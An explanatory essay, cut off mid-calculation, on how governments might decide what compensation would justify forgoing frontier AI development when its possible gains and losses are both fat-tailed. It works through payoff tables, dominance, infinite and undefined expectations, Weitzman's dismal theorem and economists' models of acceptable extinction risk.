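# Decision rules for governments when the gains and losses from AI are both fat-tailed

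## The choice facing a government and the payoff table used throughout

A government that agrees to forgo frontier AI development stops building the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, and so gives up the benefits and avoids the harms those systems would have brought it. Other states may have reason to offer money, security guarantees or access to their own systems in return. The government must then judge whether the offer is large enough, when the possible gains and losses from development may both be extreme. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) starts from the premise that people expect both large risks and large gains from increasingly powerful AI, so that a broad limit on development would sacrifice benefits as well as avoid dangers.

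The usual way to make such a choice is to weight each possible result by its probability and take the option with the higher average. This method is unreliable when the outcomes have two-sided fat tails, meaning that the probabilities of extreme losses and extreme gains fall so slowly with size that these extremes can dominate the average. The average may then be infinite or fail to exist. A government may also have no probabilities to use. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have proposed several other rules, and switching from one to another may reverse the government's choice.

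In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and some experts favour a deal similar to nuclear arms control (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In November, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, outlined legislation that includes limits on how fast AI systems improve themselves. He also called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). US legislation has largely stalled, but this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules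 as Democrats eye oversight*).

### Options, states and payoffs

Decision theory, the study of how to choose when results are uncertain, can set out a choice as a table. Each row is an option open to the decision maker, and each column is a state of the world, meaning a way things might turn out that the decision maker cannot control. Each cell holds a payoff, which is what that option yields in that state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a walk in uncertain weather. A walker with an umbrella has a comfortable stroll whether or not it rains, while a walker without one has a very comfortable stroll if it stays dry and a miserable one if it rains.

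The government's choice fits the same form. The payoffs are in index units, with today's position at 0.

| Option | Catastrophe | Modest gains | Transformation | Rival breaks out |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DEVELOP | −1,000 | 20 | 5,000 | −50 |
| RESTRAIN | 0 | 0 | 0 | −200 |

In the catastrophe column, the country's own frontier systems lead to disaster, for instance because people lose control of them or someone uses them to engineer a pandemic. Modest gains means AI proves useful in the way many earlier technologies did. Transformation means growth and scientific progress that make the economy far larger and more advanced than it is today. In the last column, another country pulls ahead of everyone else. A country with its own frontier systems then loses 50, and a country without them loses 200.

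Finke describes an early stage of such a breakout, in which a country outside an agreement acquires enough chips for a training run as large as the agreement allows. This takes it from well behind the leading signatories to roughly level with them. The fastest-built frontier data centre to date took about four months, so Finke would let signatories withdraw at four months' notice.

### What the figures assume

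These payoffs are invented for illustration, and a reader who has human extinction in mind may think −1,000 is far too small a loss next to a gain of 5,000. The table also uses a single number for each extreme, although a real catastrophe or transformation could vary in size.

The index is an interval scale, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes from an ordinal scale. An ordinal scale gives only the order of outcomes, while on an interval scale the distances between them also have meaning. The step from −200 to −50 is therefore as large as the step from 0 to 150. The size of an outcome still differs from how good it is (its utility). A country might value the first few units of growth much more than the last few, so a gain of 5,000 is not necessarily 250 times as good as a gain of 20.

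The columns should describe things that the government's choice doesn't affect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a smoker deciding whether to quit. In Leonard Savage's theory, the best-known account of choice under uncertainty, the columns would have to describe the smoker's physical susceptibility to tobacco rather than how long the smoker lives, because smoking affects lifespan. The catastrophe column can be defined in a similar way. If it means "frontier systems built in this country, by the methods it would use, would end in catastrophe", then it is true or false whichever row the government picks. This approach works less well for the last column, since a rival may speed up or slow down in response to what the government does.

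Amodei objects to a related simplification, which treats AI development as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how developers train their systems, how well they can look inside them, and whether they hold a system back when something looks wrong. If so, a single DEVELOP row is too coarse, because careful and reckless development need separate rows. That seems right, and a government with intermediate policies open to it should add rows for them. Two rows are enough for the narrower case where a government is asked to forgo frontier AI outright.

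The zeros in the RESTRAIN row mean that a country that holds back stays where it is today, safe from the catastrophe but without a share in the transformation. Treating that country as safe makes restraint look better than it would on Finke's view that the important risks fall on all of humanity, whoever builds the systems.

### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The table deliberately omits probabilities. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) drew the classic distinction between "risk", which people can measure, and "uncertainty", which they cannot. A casino faces risk because it knows the odds on its wheels. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a summit may have full weather statistics for the region but must still judge how far to trust them and whether they apply that day. A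 government considering frontier AI lacks even the statistics, because no transformation or catastrophe of this kind has happened before.

In current usage, a decision maker faces Knightian uncertainty when they can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Deep uncertainty is broader. According to *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a guide from the American policy research organisation RAND, it exists when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the models that describe how a system works, the probabilities of its key variables, or the value of the outcomes.

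Many economists treat "Knightian uncertainty" and "deep uncertainty" as synonyms. Dominitz and Manski (2025) do so in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, and add "ambiguity" as a third name. The distinction is worth keeping for AI. Officials face Knightian uncertainty if they accept the four columns and their payoffs and lack only the odds. They face deep uncertainty if they dispute whether a catastrophe is possible at all, or how to weigh deaths in this generation against prosperity in later ones. In that case they would not agree on what to write in the cells, so writing the table down already treats a deeply uncertain choice as a Knightian one.

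The payoff table also has no column for an outcome of AI development that nobody has yet conceived of, so such an outcome cannot influence the choice. Standard decision theory assumes that the decision maker considers nothing outside the list of states, which Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, describes as a list of "known unknowns".

### Dominance, and why the choice needs a rule

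Dominitz and Manski, whose main subject is whether AI systems can cope with missing data, divide decision making under uncertainty into two steps. The first is to discard dominated options. Write w(a, s) for the payoff of option a in state s. Option a is weakly dominated if some other option b satisfies

w(b, s) ≥ w(a, s) in every state s, and w(b, s) > w(a, s) in at least one.

Someone who picks *a* over *b* can then never gain from that choice and may lose. Nearly all researchers agree that a decision maker should drop options like *a*, at least when finding them takes no effort.

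Neither row of the payoff table meets the definition. DEVELOP is ahead by 20 if gains are modest, by 5,000 in a transformation and by 150 if a rival breaks out, but RESTRAIN is ahead by 1,000 in a catastrophe. The test uses only the order of the two payoffs within each column, so any scale that preserved that order would give the same result.

However, restraint survives the test only because of the catastrophe column. Without it, DEVELOP is better in every remaining state, so an official who is certain that no catastrophe can happen needs no decision rule and has no reason to restrain without compensation. Dominitz and Manski warn against this kind of shortcut. A list of states that is shorter than the evidence warrants makes some options look dominated when they are not, while a list that is too long keeps options that a realistic list would eliminate. They use "incredible certitude" for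 a strong belief that lacks a credible foundation, and "nihilist" for a decision maker who disregards credible information and so takes almost anything to be possible. They concede that "credible" and "realistic" are hard to define. Much of the dispute over AI policy is about which states belong in the table, and a decision rule cannot settle that.

The second step is to choose among the remaining options, and Dominitz and Manski hold that there is no single best way to do this. They quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote in 1967 that "situations in which a best decision rule exists are rare and uninteresting". Manski gives the simplest case, with two actions and two states. Action A gives the better result in the first state and action B in the second. A planner who does not know which state is the true one cannot maximise welfare, and can claim only that either action is reasonable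 under some stated criterion. The payoff table presents the same problem with two more columns. A government may still have good grounds for preferring one criterion, but those grounds have to come from outside the table, from arguments about what a government owes its citizens or how far it can trust its own estimates.

### Sufficient and contingent compensation

An offer of compensation changes the RESTRAIN row. Let c be a transfer, in index units, that the government receives whatever happens, and assume that it adds one for one to the payoff of restraint. RESTRAIN then yields c in each of the first three states and c − 200 if a rival breaks out. This assumption ignores some complications. For example, the payer might default, or the money might buy less security after a breakout than before it.

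Sufficient compensation is the smallest transfer at which a given rule ranks restraint at least as high as development. Two governments that agree on every figure in the table can therefore require different transfers if they use different rules.

Dominance sets an upper limit on those prices. As c rises, the payoff from RESTRAIN equals that from DEVELOP at 20 in the modest-gains column, 150 in the rival column, and 5,000 in the transformation column. At 5,000, restraint weakly dominates development, so any rule that respects dominance must rank it at least as high. For every offer from 0 up to 5,000, neither option dominates and the choice depends on the rule. Nearly all of this range comes from the transformation column, since a government that thought a transformation impossible could accept 150 on grounds of dominance alone.

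The payer can promise different amounts in different states. Contingent compensation is due only if a named state of the world comes about, and proposals to share the benefits of AI with countries that do not build it often take this form. Suppose the payer promises 20 if gains prove modest, 5,000 in a transformation, 150 if a rival breaks out, and nothing in a catastrophe. RESTRAIN then beats DEVELOP by 1,000 in a catastrophe and equals it in the other three states, so it weakly dominates. An unconditional 5,000 also makes RESTRAIN weakly dominant, but with contingent compensation the payer owes that much only in a world that has become much richer.

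Such a contract works only if the parties can tell which state has occurred. A country that never builds frontier AI cannot observe what its own systems would have done. Dominitz and Manski make the same point about medicine and social policy, where no one can see how a person who received treatment B would have fared under treatment A. The parties would have to tie payment to events visible even when the country holds back, such as a transformation that begins abroad or a rival's breakout.

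## How expected values become infinite or undefined

Each cell of the payoff table holds one finite number, so each row has a finite average whatever probabilities a government assigns to the four columns. A row may have no finite average if a column instead covers a range of outcomes with no largest member. A transformation might yield 5,000, 50,000, 500,000 and so on, with each payoff less likely than the last. The average is then finite only if the probabilities shrink faster than the payoffs grow. Mathematicians have studied such averages since the early eighteenth century, at first through imaginary games of chance.

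### The St. Petersburg game

A player tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the player wins 2^n dollars, so the prize is $2 for heads on the first toss, $4 for heads on the second and $8 for heads on the third. The probability that the first head comes on toss n is 1/2^n, and the expected prize is

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞.

Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the puzzle in 1713. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains that someone who maximises expected money should pay any finite fee to play the game once, even though the prize is $4 or less three-quarters of the time.

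The expected prize grows without limit, even though every possible prize is finite, because each further toss adds $1 to it, however unlikely that toss is. If the bank can pay at most 2^m dollars, the expected prize is only m + 1 dollars. That is $21 if the bank has about a million dollars (2^20) and $41 if it has about a trillion (2^40).

Gabriel Cramer in 1728 and Daniel Bernoulli in 1738 replied that people should average the usefulness, or utility, of money rather than the money itself. If utility is the logarithm of the prize, the game is worth the same as $4 for certain. But if the nth prize is raised to e^(2^n) dollars, its logarithm is 2^n, so the expected utility is infinite again. Prizes that grow fast enough make expected utility infinite for any utility function that has no upper limit.

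An option that offers even a small chance of playing the game also has infinite expected value, because any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinity. Suppose DEVELOP carried a one-in-a-billion chance of a gain with this structure, and its losses could not exceed 1,000. Its expected payoff would be infinite, so no fixed transfer could match it.

### The Pasadena game

The philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek added losses to the game in 2004. The coin works as before, but heads on toss n now pays (−1)^(n−1) × 2^n/n. The player wins 2 if the first head comes on toss one, loses 2 if it comes on toss two, wins 8/3 on toss three and loses 4 on toss four. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives

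1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − … = ln 2, or about 0.69.

This looks like a modest and well-behaved value. However, the total depends on the order of the terms. Taking two losses after each gain gives

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + … = ½ ln 2, or about 0.35,

although both sums contain exactly the same terms, once each. The gains alone (1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …) add up to infinity, and the losses alone add up to minus infinity. To make the total come to 100, one can add gains until the sum passes 100, then losses until it drops below, then gains again. The terms shrink towards zero, so the sum closes in on 100. By a theorem of Bernhard Riemann, some order of the terms produces any number one likes, or infinity in either direction.

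Nover and Hájek argue against treating the order of the tosses as the correct order for calculating the game's expected value. In their example, someone writes each possible payoff on a card, drops the cards and picks them up in a different order. The game has not changed, so its value should not change either. This argument is stronger for a government than for a gambler, because coin tosses happen in a sequence, while the possible results of AI development have no natural order.

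The Altadena game is better than the Pasadena game because it pays one dollar more in every case, but comparing averages cannot show this, since neither game has an expected value. The standard axioms of decision theory don't show it either. Hájek and Nover, in *Complex Expectations*, report a proof by Terrence Fine that any finite values for the Pasadena, Altadena and St. Petersburg games are consistent with those axioms, even values that put Pasadena above Altadena. *Perplexing expectations* suggests that extra axioms might settle the matter. Philosophers have also proposed weaker kinds of expectation, but Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, argues that one of these may be a very poor guide to what a single play is worth.

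### How cut-offs fix the sign of the average

The same thing happens when payoffs vary smoothly. Let x be the payoff from development, and let its probability density be

f(x) = 1/(2x²) for x ≥ 1 and for x ≤ −1, and zero in between.

In a simple example, gains and losses are equally likely, and the probability of a gain larger than G is 1/(2G). Multiplying G by ten therefore divides that probability by ten, and losses follow the same pattern.

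An analyst who wants a finite answer might ignore gains above some size G and losses above some size L. The gains contribute the integral of x × 1/(2x²) from 1 to G, which is ½ ln G. The losses contribute −½ ln L. The mean is therefore

½ ln G − ½ ln L = ½ ln(G/L).

With G = 1,000,000 and L = 1,000, this comes to ½ ln 1,000, or about +3.45. Swapping the two cut-offs gives about −3.45, which turns development from a good bet into a bad one even though the distribution is the same.

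The exact method of cutting off the tails hardly matters. Rescaling the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one changes the mean by less than 0.002. If the analyst counts every gain beyond G as G and every loss beyond L as L, the expected gain and the expected loss each grow by ½, so the mean stays the same. Moving the cut-offs further out doesn't produce a single answer. If G is always 1,000 times L, the mean stays at 3.45 however large both become, but if G is the square of L, the mean rises without limit.

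Because the distribution is symmetrical, setting G equal to L gives a mean of zero. This choice assumes that AI's largest possible gain and largest possible loss are the same size, which few people would believe. The payoff table stops at a gain of 5,000 and a loss of 1,000, and using those figures as the cut-offs here gives a mean of about +0.80.

A fat-tailed distribution can still have a finite mean. *Understanding the Improbable* (Conte and Kelly, 2021), a survey of fat tails in environmental economics, gives the general rule. If the probability of exceeding x falls in proportion to x^(−k), then the average of x^m is infinite for every m of k or more. The density above has k = 1, which is just low enough to make the average gain and the average loss infinite. Studies of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, have put k at 2, which makes the variance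 infinite but leaves the mean finite. Even then, the average harm may be infinite if harm rises much faster than the outcomes do. The best-known argument of this kind comes from climate economics.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asks how much people should give up today to protect consumption about two centuries from now. Let C be future consumption after climate damage, as a multiple of today's. In his model, ln C equals a known mean plus s times a random shock, where the scale parameter s determines how widely outcomes spread. If the shock is normally distributed and s is known, very low values of C are so improbable that the calculation gives a finite answer.

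People have to estimate s from a limited number of observations, which can make a very large s improbable but cannot rule it out. In Weitzman's model, the probability of a large s falls only as a power of its size. A forecast must average over all possible values of s. If the shock is normal, this average is a Student-t distribution, which looks almost normal in the middle but has power-law tails. More data make the tails thinner, but they remain power-law tails for any finite amount of data. The shock does not have to be normal, since even a bounded shock can produce catastrophe if its scale is unknown.

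The middle of a distribution is also a poor guide to its tails. Weitzman's later article, *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), fitted two curves to the same median climate sensitivity of 3°C and the same 15% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. The chance of exceeding 10°C was 7 in 10 million under a thin-tailed normal curve and 1.4%, about 20,000 times higher, under a fat-tailed Pareto curve.

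Under the utility functions that economists usually assume, an extra unit of consumption becomes worth more and more as consumption, C, approaches zero. If its value is 1/C², each halving of C makes it four times as valuable. As ln C falls, this value grows exponentially, while the probability of such low consumption shrinks only as a power of |ln C|. The value eventually grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the amount that people today should give up for one guaranteed unit of future consumption is infinite.

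Weitzman avoids a literal infinity by setting a floor under consumption, below which society in effect dies. He ties the floor to a parameter λ that resembles the value of a statistical life. Economists calculate that value from what people pay to reduce small risks of death. Someone who pays $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk, for example, values a statistical life at $10 million. Similarly, λ is the rate at which a whole society would trade consumption against the risk of its own destruction. Weitzman puts the value of an individual life at roughly 100 times annual consumption per person, and thinks the figure for civilisation is presumably much higher.

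One of his examples shows how much depends on λ. With relative risk aversion of 2 (a measure of how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer), the utility of consumption C is 1 + λ − 1/C, and it reaches zero at a floor of 1/(1 + λ). A society consuming 1 therefore has utility λ. If it faces a probability q of destruction, the largest share w of consumption that it would give up to remove the risk satisfies

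1 + λ − 1/(1 − w) = (1 − q)λ, so w = qλ/(1 + qλ).

With q = 0.005 and λ = 1,000, the society would pay 83% of its consumption. With λ = 100, it would pay 33%.

The formula also shows why the tail matters. A higher λ lowers the floor, so the probability q of reaching it falls. Raising λ from 1,000 to 1,000,000 roughly doubles the distance to the floor in terms of ln C. If ln C is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, q falls by a factor of more than 10^31 and the product qλ falls almost to zero. If the tail probability instead falls as the fourth power of that distance, q falls by a factor of only 16, and qλ becomes about 60 times larger. In this second case, as λ keeps rising, willingness to pay approaches everything the society consumes.

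Weitzman showed that for any finite amount of data and any power-law prior (the belief about s before the data come in), the price of a guaranteed unit of future consumption rises without limit as λ does. He called this result the dismal theorem, but later described infinity as a "side show". The practical problem is that a finite answer depends heavily on λ, or on any other limit the analyst imposes, and nobody knows the right value. Other economists have disputed how much this matters for policy.

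The theorem concerns only the downside. A Student-t distribution also has a fat upper tail, but an extra unit of consumption is almost worthless when consumption is already very high, so that tail adds nothing to the price. Weitzman therefore thought that a fatter lower tail clearly calls for more caution, though it was unclear how much more. He included "runaway computer systems" in his list of other possible catastrophes but did not consider the benefits the same systems might bring if they went well.

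If the gains also have infinite expected utility, the analyst can no longer be sure even whether the expected value of development is positive or negative, as in the example with cut-offs. Looking further into the lower tail makes development appear worse, and looking further into the upper tail makes it appear better. This happens only if people's utility functions continue to place enough value on extreme gains.

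### Which utility functions allow the problem

Relative risk aversion is the percentage by which the value of an extra unit of consumption falls when consumption rises by one per cent. In the family of utility functions with constant relative risk aversion, this percentage, written η, is the same at every level of consumption. Utility is C^(1−η)/(1−η), or ln C when η is 1, where C is consumption. *Explaining the Characteristics of the Power (CRRA) Utility Family* (Wakker, 2008) reports that researchers use this family more often than any other to fit utility functions to data. Functions with different values of η behave very differently when consumption is very low or very high.

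| Relative risk aversion | Utility of C | As C approaches 0 | As C grows without limit | Ways expected utility can fail to be finite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 2√C | 0 | +∞ | +∞ |
| 1 | ln C | −∞ | +∞ | +∞, −∞ or undefined |
| 2 | −1/C | −∞ | 0 | −∞ |

Utility has a ceiling but no floor for any value above 1, as it does for 2, and a floor but no ceiling for any value below 1, as it does for ½.

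The ceiling on utility limits the risk a country should accept for growth from AI. With η = 2, today's consumption of 1 has a utility of −1. Growth can raise this towards 0 but never to 0, while losing half of consumption lowers it to −2. A country should therefore refuse a gamble with equal chances of growth, however large, and of losing half its consumption. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models human extinction and AI-driven abundance, similarly finds that under realistic risk aversion, abundance cannot outweigh the expected loss from extinction unless utility has no upper limit.

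In *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001), John Geweke found that small changes in the assumed distribution or in prior information can mean that expected utility no longer exists. Ñíguez, Paya and colleagues explain why in *On the stability of the constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility* (2012). Unless η is 1, expected utility is a constant multiplied by the average of e^((1−η)x), where x is ln C. That average is finite for every η if x is normally distributed, but infinite for every η other than 1 if x follows a Student-t distribution. In 598 months of US consumption growth, Ñíguez and colleagues found too many extreme months for a normal distribution, though three of those months account for part of the excess.

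Suppose two governments hold the same Student-t forecast for consumption under development, but one has relative risk aversion of 1.1 and the other 0.9. The first has an expected utility of −∞ and should restrain development even if offered nothing in return, while the second has an expected utility of +∞ and should refuse every offer to restrain it. At exactly 1, expected utility is the average of ln C, which is finite if the tails are thin enough for the distribution to have more than one degree of freedom. Estimates of risk aversion are nowhere near precise enough to justify such different decisions, although Weitzman considers 2 a plausible value.

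Expected utility can be undefined only if utility is unlimited in both directions. Within this family, only logarithmic utility meets that condition, and even then the expectation is undefined only if ln C has tails as fat as those of the density 1/(2x²). Utility can also be unlimited in both directions if a government's relative risk aversion is above 1 when it is poor and below 1 when it is rich, or if the government treats the index units of the payoff table as utility.

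If utility has both a floor and a ceiling, expected utility cannot be infinite or undefined. For example, the function C/(1 + C) always lies between 0 and 1. Its relative risk aversion rises from 0 towards 2 as consumption grows, the reverse of the pattern just described. *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy* proposes several functions of this type. Its starting point is that gambles with infinite expected utility contradict the axioms of expected utility theory, so one must either exclude such gambles or bound utility.

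The continuity axiom requires that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Suppose A is $1, B is $2 and C is a prize of infinite value. Any chance of C, however small, makes the gamble better than $2, and with no chance of C the gamble is worth only $1. No probability of C makes the gamble exactly as good as $2, which violates the axiom.

### An infinite price and no price

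We assume that a government that refrains from developing AI and receives any finite transfer has a finite expected utility. Under the expected utility rule, how much compensation is enough then depends on whether the gains and losses from development each contribute a finite or an infinite amount to the expected utility of development.

| Contribution of gains | Contribution of losses | Expected utility of DEVELOP | Sufficient compensation |
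|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | Finite | Finite | Can be computed |
| Infinite | Finite | +∞ | No finite transfer is enough |
| Finite | Infinite | −∞ | Zero is already enough |
| Infinite | Infinite | Undefined | No price exists |

An infinite price differs from a missing one, although in both cases the payer cannot offer a sum that would be acceptable under the rule. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) distinguishes a gamble with an infinite expectation, which is better than any guaranteed finite payoff, from one with an undefined expectation, which is incomparable with such a payoff. When the expected utility of DEVELOP is +∞, the rule ranks development above every offer, which gives the government a reason to refuse.

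When the expectation is undefined, the rule cannot compare the options. It gives the government no reason to accept an offer of 1,000 or to refuse an offer of 1. Raising the offer by any finite amount leaves the difference between the options undefined. Restraint with 1,000 is still better than restraint with 1, but that follows from dominance, not from expected values. Dominance also set the upper limit of 5,000 on the price in the payoff table, and that limit disappears once the gains from a transformation have no maximum.

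An official can always get a finite figure by cutting off the tails, but the figure depends on the cut-offs. Suppose that index units count as utility, that the density 1/(2x²) describes development, and that restraint without payment is worth 0. If the official ignores gains above 1,000,000 and losses above 1,000, the government would need a payment of 3.45 to restrain development. If the cut-offs are swapped, the price is −3.45, which means the government should be willing to pay to restrain it.

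## The case for keeping expected utility

Defenders of expected utility argue that a government needs no other rule, because the infinite expected values come from the models and not from AI itself. A country has finite land, people and energy, so an analyst who finds that AI development is infinitely good or infinitely bad has probably made a poor assumption about utility or about the tails. Correcting that assumption gives restraint a finite value.

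Tarsney, who doubts that expected utility maximisation holds as a general rule, sets out two standard arguments for it. The first relies on the law of large numbers. Over a long series of independent risky choices, someone who always takes the option with the higher expectation will almost certainly do better than someone who follows any given alternative rule. The second relies on representation theorems, which prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if maximising the expectation of some utility function. The first argument is weak here because a state decides only once or a few times whether to build frontier AI, and a catastrophe could end the series. The case for the rule therefore depends mostly on the axioms, which also apply to single choices.

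### Replies to the dismal theorem

Economists have debated these infinities most fully in response to Weitzman's dismal theorem, in which fat tails make the price of protecting future consumption rise without limit. The climate economist William Nordhaus shows in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that fat tails alone do not produce this result. Suppose the probability density of consumption c near zero is proportional to c^k, so that a smaller k means a fatter tail. With relative risk aversion η, an extra unit of consumption is worth c^(−η), and the average of c^(−η) is finite whenever η is below k + 1.

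Nordhaus used falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 to estimate k at about 2.3 to 4.5. At k = 3, the average becomes infinite only if risk aversion is at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

This evidence is weaker for AI than it looks. The data cover wars, revolutions and commodity slumps that countries survived, and none of these resembles human extinction. Nordhaus also assumes that consumption follows a power law, while Weitzman applies the power law to the logarithm of consumption, an assumption that makes the average infinite at any positive level of risk aversion. Nordhaus acknowledges that the choice of variable is an important assumption.

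Nordhaus's objection to utility without a floor is stronger. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, a society that could deflect an asteroid for $10 trillion should pay even if the chance of an impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Real societies tolerate tiny risks of destruction when removing them would be ruinously expensive. Nordhaus also points out that the theorem does not compare policies. If no available policy can prevent the worst outcomes, they have no bearing on the choice. By the same reasoning, a government could disregard an AI catastrophe that other countries would cause anyway.

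Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, rejects most replies to Weitzman but accepts the criticism of the utility function. He replaces constant relative risk aversion with a function that can be written as

U(c) = −(ν + c/η)^(1−η), with ν > 0 and η > 1.

Relative risk aversion is then 0 at zero consumption and rises towards η as consumption grows. Utility never falls below −ν^(1−η). Millner tested the function with η = 4 and a distribution for ln c so fat-tailed that it has no mean. The value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption was finite. It changed by a factor of about 100 million between ν = 0.001 and ν = 1, but changed little once ν was above about 1.

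Weitzman had already dismissed such bounds as arbitrary, since they replace infinity with an arbitrarily large finite number. Millner answers that they look arbitrary only to someone who treats constant relative risk aversion as the norm. He adds that choices are less sensitive to the tails than valuations are. He cites Graciela Chichilnisky's theorem that if utility is bounded, a preference for one policy over another is unaffected by any change to outcomes whose total probability is small enough.

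How improbable an event must be before a government can ignore it depends on the bound on utility. Suppose policy A beats policy B by D in expected utility, and utility always lies within a range of width R. Changing what happens in an event of probability ε can shift the comparison by at most 2εR, so A still beats B if ε is below D/(2R). In Millner's function with η = 4, R is 1 when ν = 1 and a billion when ν = 0.001. For the same margin D, a government with ν = 0.001 must therefore consider events a billion times less likely than a government with ν = 1 must.

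### How much extinction risk growth could justify

The growth economist Charles Jones applies expected utility directly to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He sets the utility of death to 0 and bases the utility of being alive on what Americans pay for safety, which puts the value of a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six times annual consumption per person. Utility is then 6 + ln c when relative risk aversion is 1 and 7 − 1/c when it is 2, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's.

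In his main model, consumption grows by 2% a year without AI, and 1% of people die each year. AI raises growth to 10% but may kill everyone as soon as society adopts it. A planner should adopt it if the extinction risk is below

δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI)/(welfare with AI, if it succeeds).

Jones calculated this cut-off for several versions of success.

| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
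|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At a risk aversion of 2, people today already have a utility of 6 out of a possible 7, so infinite consumption can add little. At 1 or lower, utility has no ceiling, so the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption, a result Jones calls "unappealing".

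Lower mortality has a large effect because the ceiling on utility from consumption does not limit the value of longer lives. Halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, which can justify an extinction risk of more than 25% even at a risk aversion of 3. Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and a risk aversion of 2, a much lower discount rate reduces the highest acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if mortality stays the same, but raises it from 30.4% to 91.2% if mortality halves.

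In a simpler version of the model, the decision depends heavily on the risk estimate. Society chooses how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. If that risk is 1%, a planner with log utility runs the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If the risk is 2%, the same planner never turns the AI on.

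Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner make a similar comparison in *The Economics of p(doom)*. With growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 45% under log utility, 0.28% at a risk aversion of 1.5 and about 0.001% at 2. Jones's cut-off at a risk aversion of 2 is thousands of times higher, even though he assumes slower growth.

Jones's results differ from Growiec and Prettner's mainly because they assume different levels of consumption at which life stops being worth living. At a risk aversion of 2, Jones's utility function reaches zero at one-seventh of today's consumption. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount, which would make a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption. People pay far less than that for safety, so Jones's figures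 are the better guide at this level of risk aversion.

Growiec and Prettner also show that welfare can be infinite without any fat tail. At a risk aversion of 0.7, utility eventually grows 0.3 times as fast as consumption. If utility grows faster than the discount rate, welfare summed over an endless future is infinite. With AI-driven growth of 20% and a discount rate of 5%, for example, the planner accepts any extinction risk short of certainty. At a discount rate of 0.2%, even ordinary growth of 1.75% makes welfare infinite, so the planner cannot compare development with restraint. The same planner rejects AI if it is certain to cause extinction at some later date, however distant. Growiec and Prettner prefer risk aversion values above 1, which most estimates for individuals support.

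Economists also have reasons to doubt that AI would make consumption infinite. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that tasks machines cannot yet do are weak links that hold back the whole economy. In a related talk, he noted that software makes up about 2% of GDP, so an infinite supply of it would by itself make the economy only about 2% richer. This limit weakens as AI automates the remaining tasks, and growth can accelerate sharply in his simulations. Weak links may also make the harms arrive sooner, because damage to a single link can have severe effects.

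The standard method can also guide smaller decisions. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI poses a 1% risk of extinction over ten years and that spending could remove half of that risk. Without counting future generations, he finds that the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP. In simulations with other assumptions, the best level averaged about 8% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them.

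### What a state would have to be offered

Jones's utility functions can also be used to calculate how much a country would have to be paid to hold back from developing AI. Suppose that development carries a 5% risk of extinction and otherwise multiplies consumption by 55, while a country that holds back without payment stays at today's consumption of 1. The payment must raise that country's consumption to a level c that gives the same expected utility as development.

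With log utility, 6 + ln c = 0.95 × (6 + ln 55), so c ≈ 33.

With risk aversion of 2, 7 − 1/c = 0.95 × (7 − 1/55), so c ≈ 2.7.

At a risk aversion of 3, c is only about 1.24. Governments that agree on the outcomes, the probabilities and the value of life today could therefore demand either a 33-fold rise in consumption or a 24% rise, depending on their risk aversion. No payer today could make a large country 33 times richer, so such an offer would be credible only from a country that had already gone through its own transformation.

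### Equal probabilities and the payoff table

To apply expected utility to the payoff table, a government must first supply probabilities. One traditional suggestion is to treat the states as equally likely when there is no reason to think any of them likelier than another. If index units count as utility, DEVELOP then averages

(−1,000 + 20 + 5,000 − 50)/4 = 992.5,

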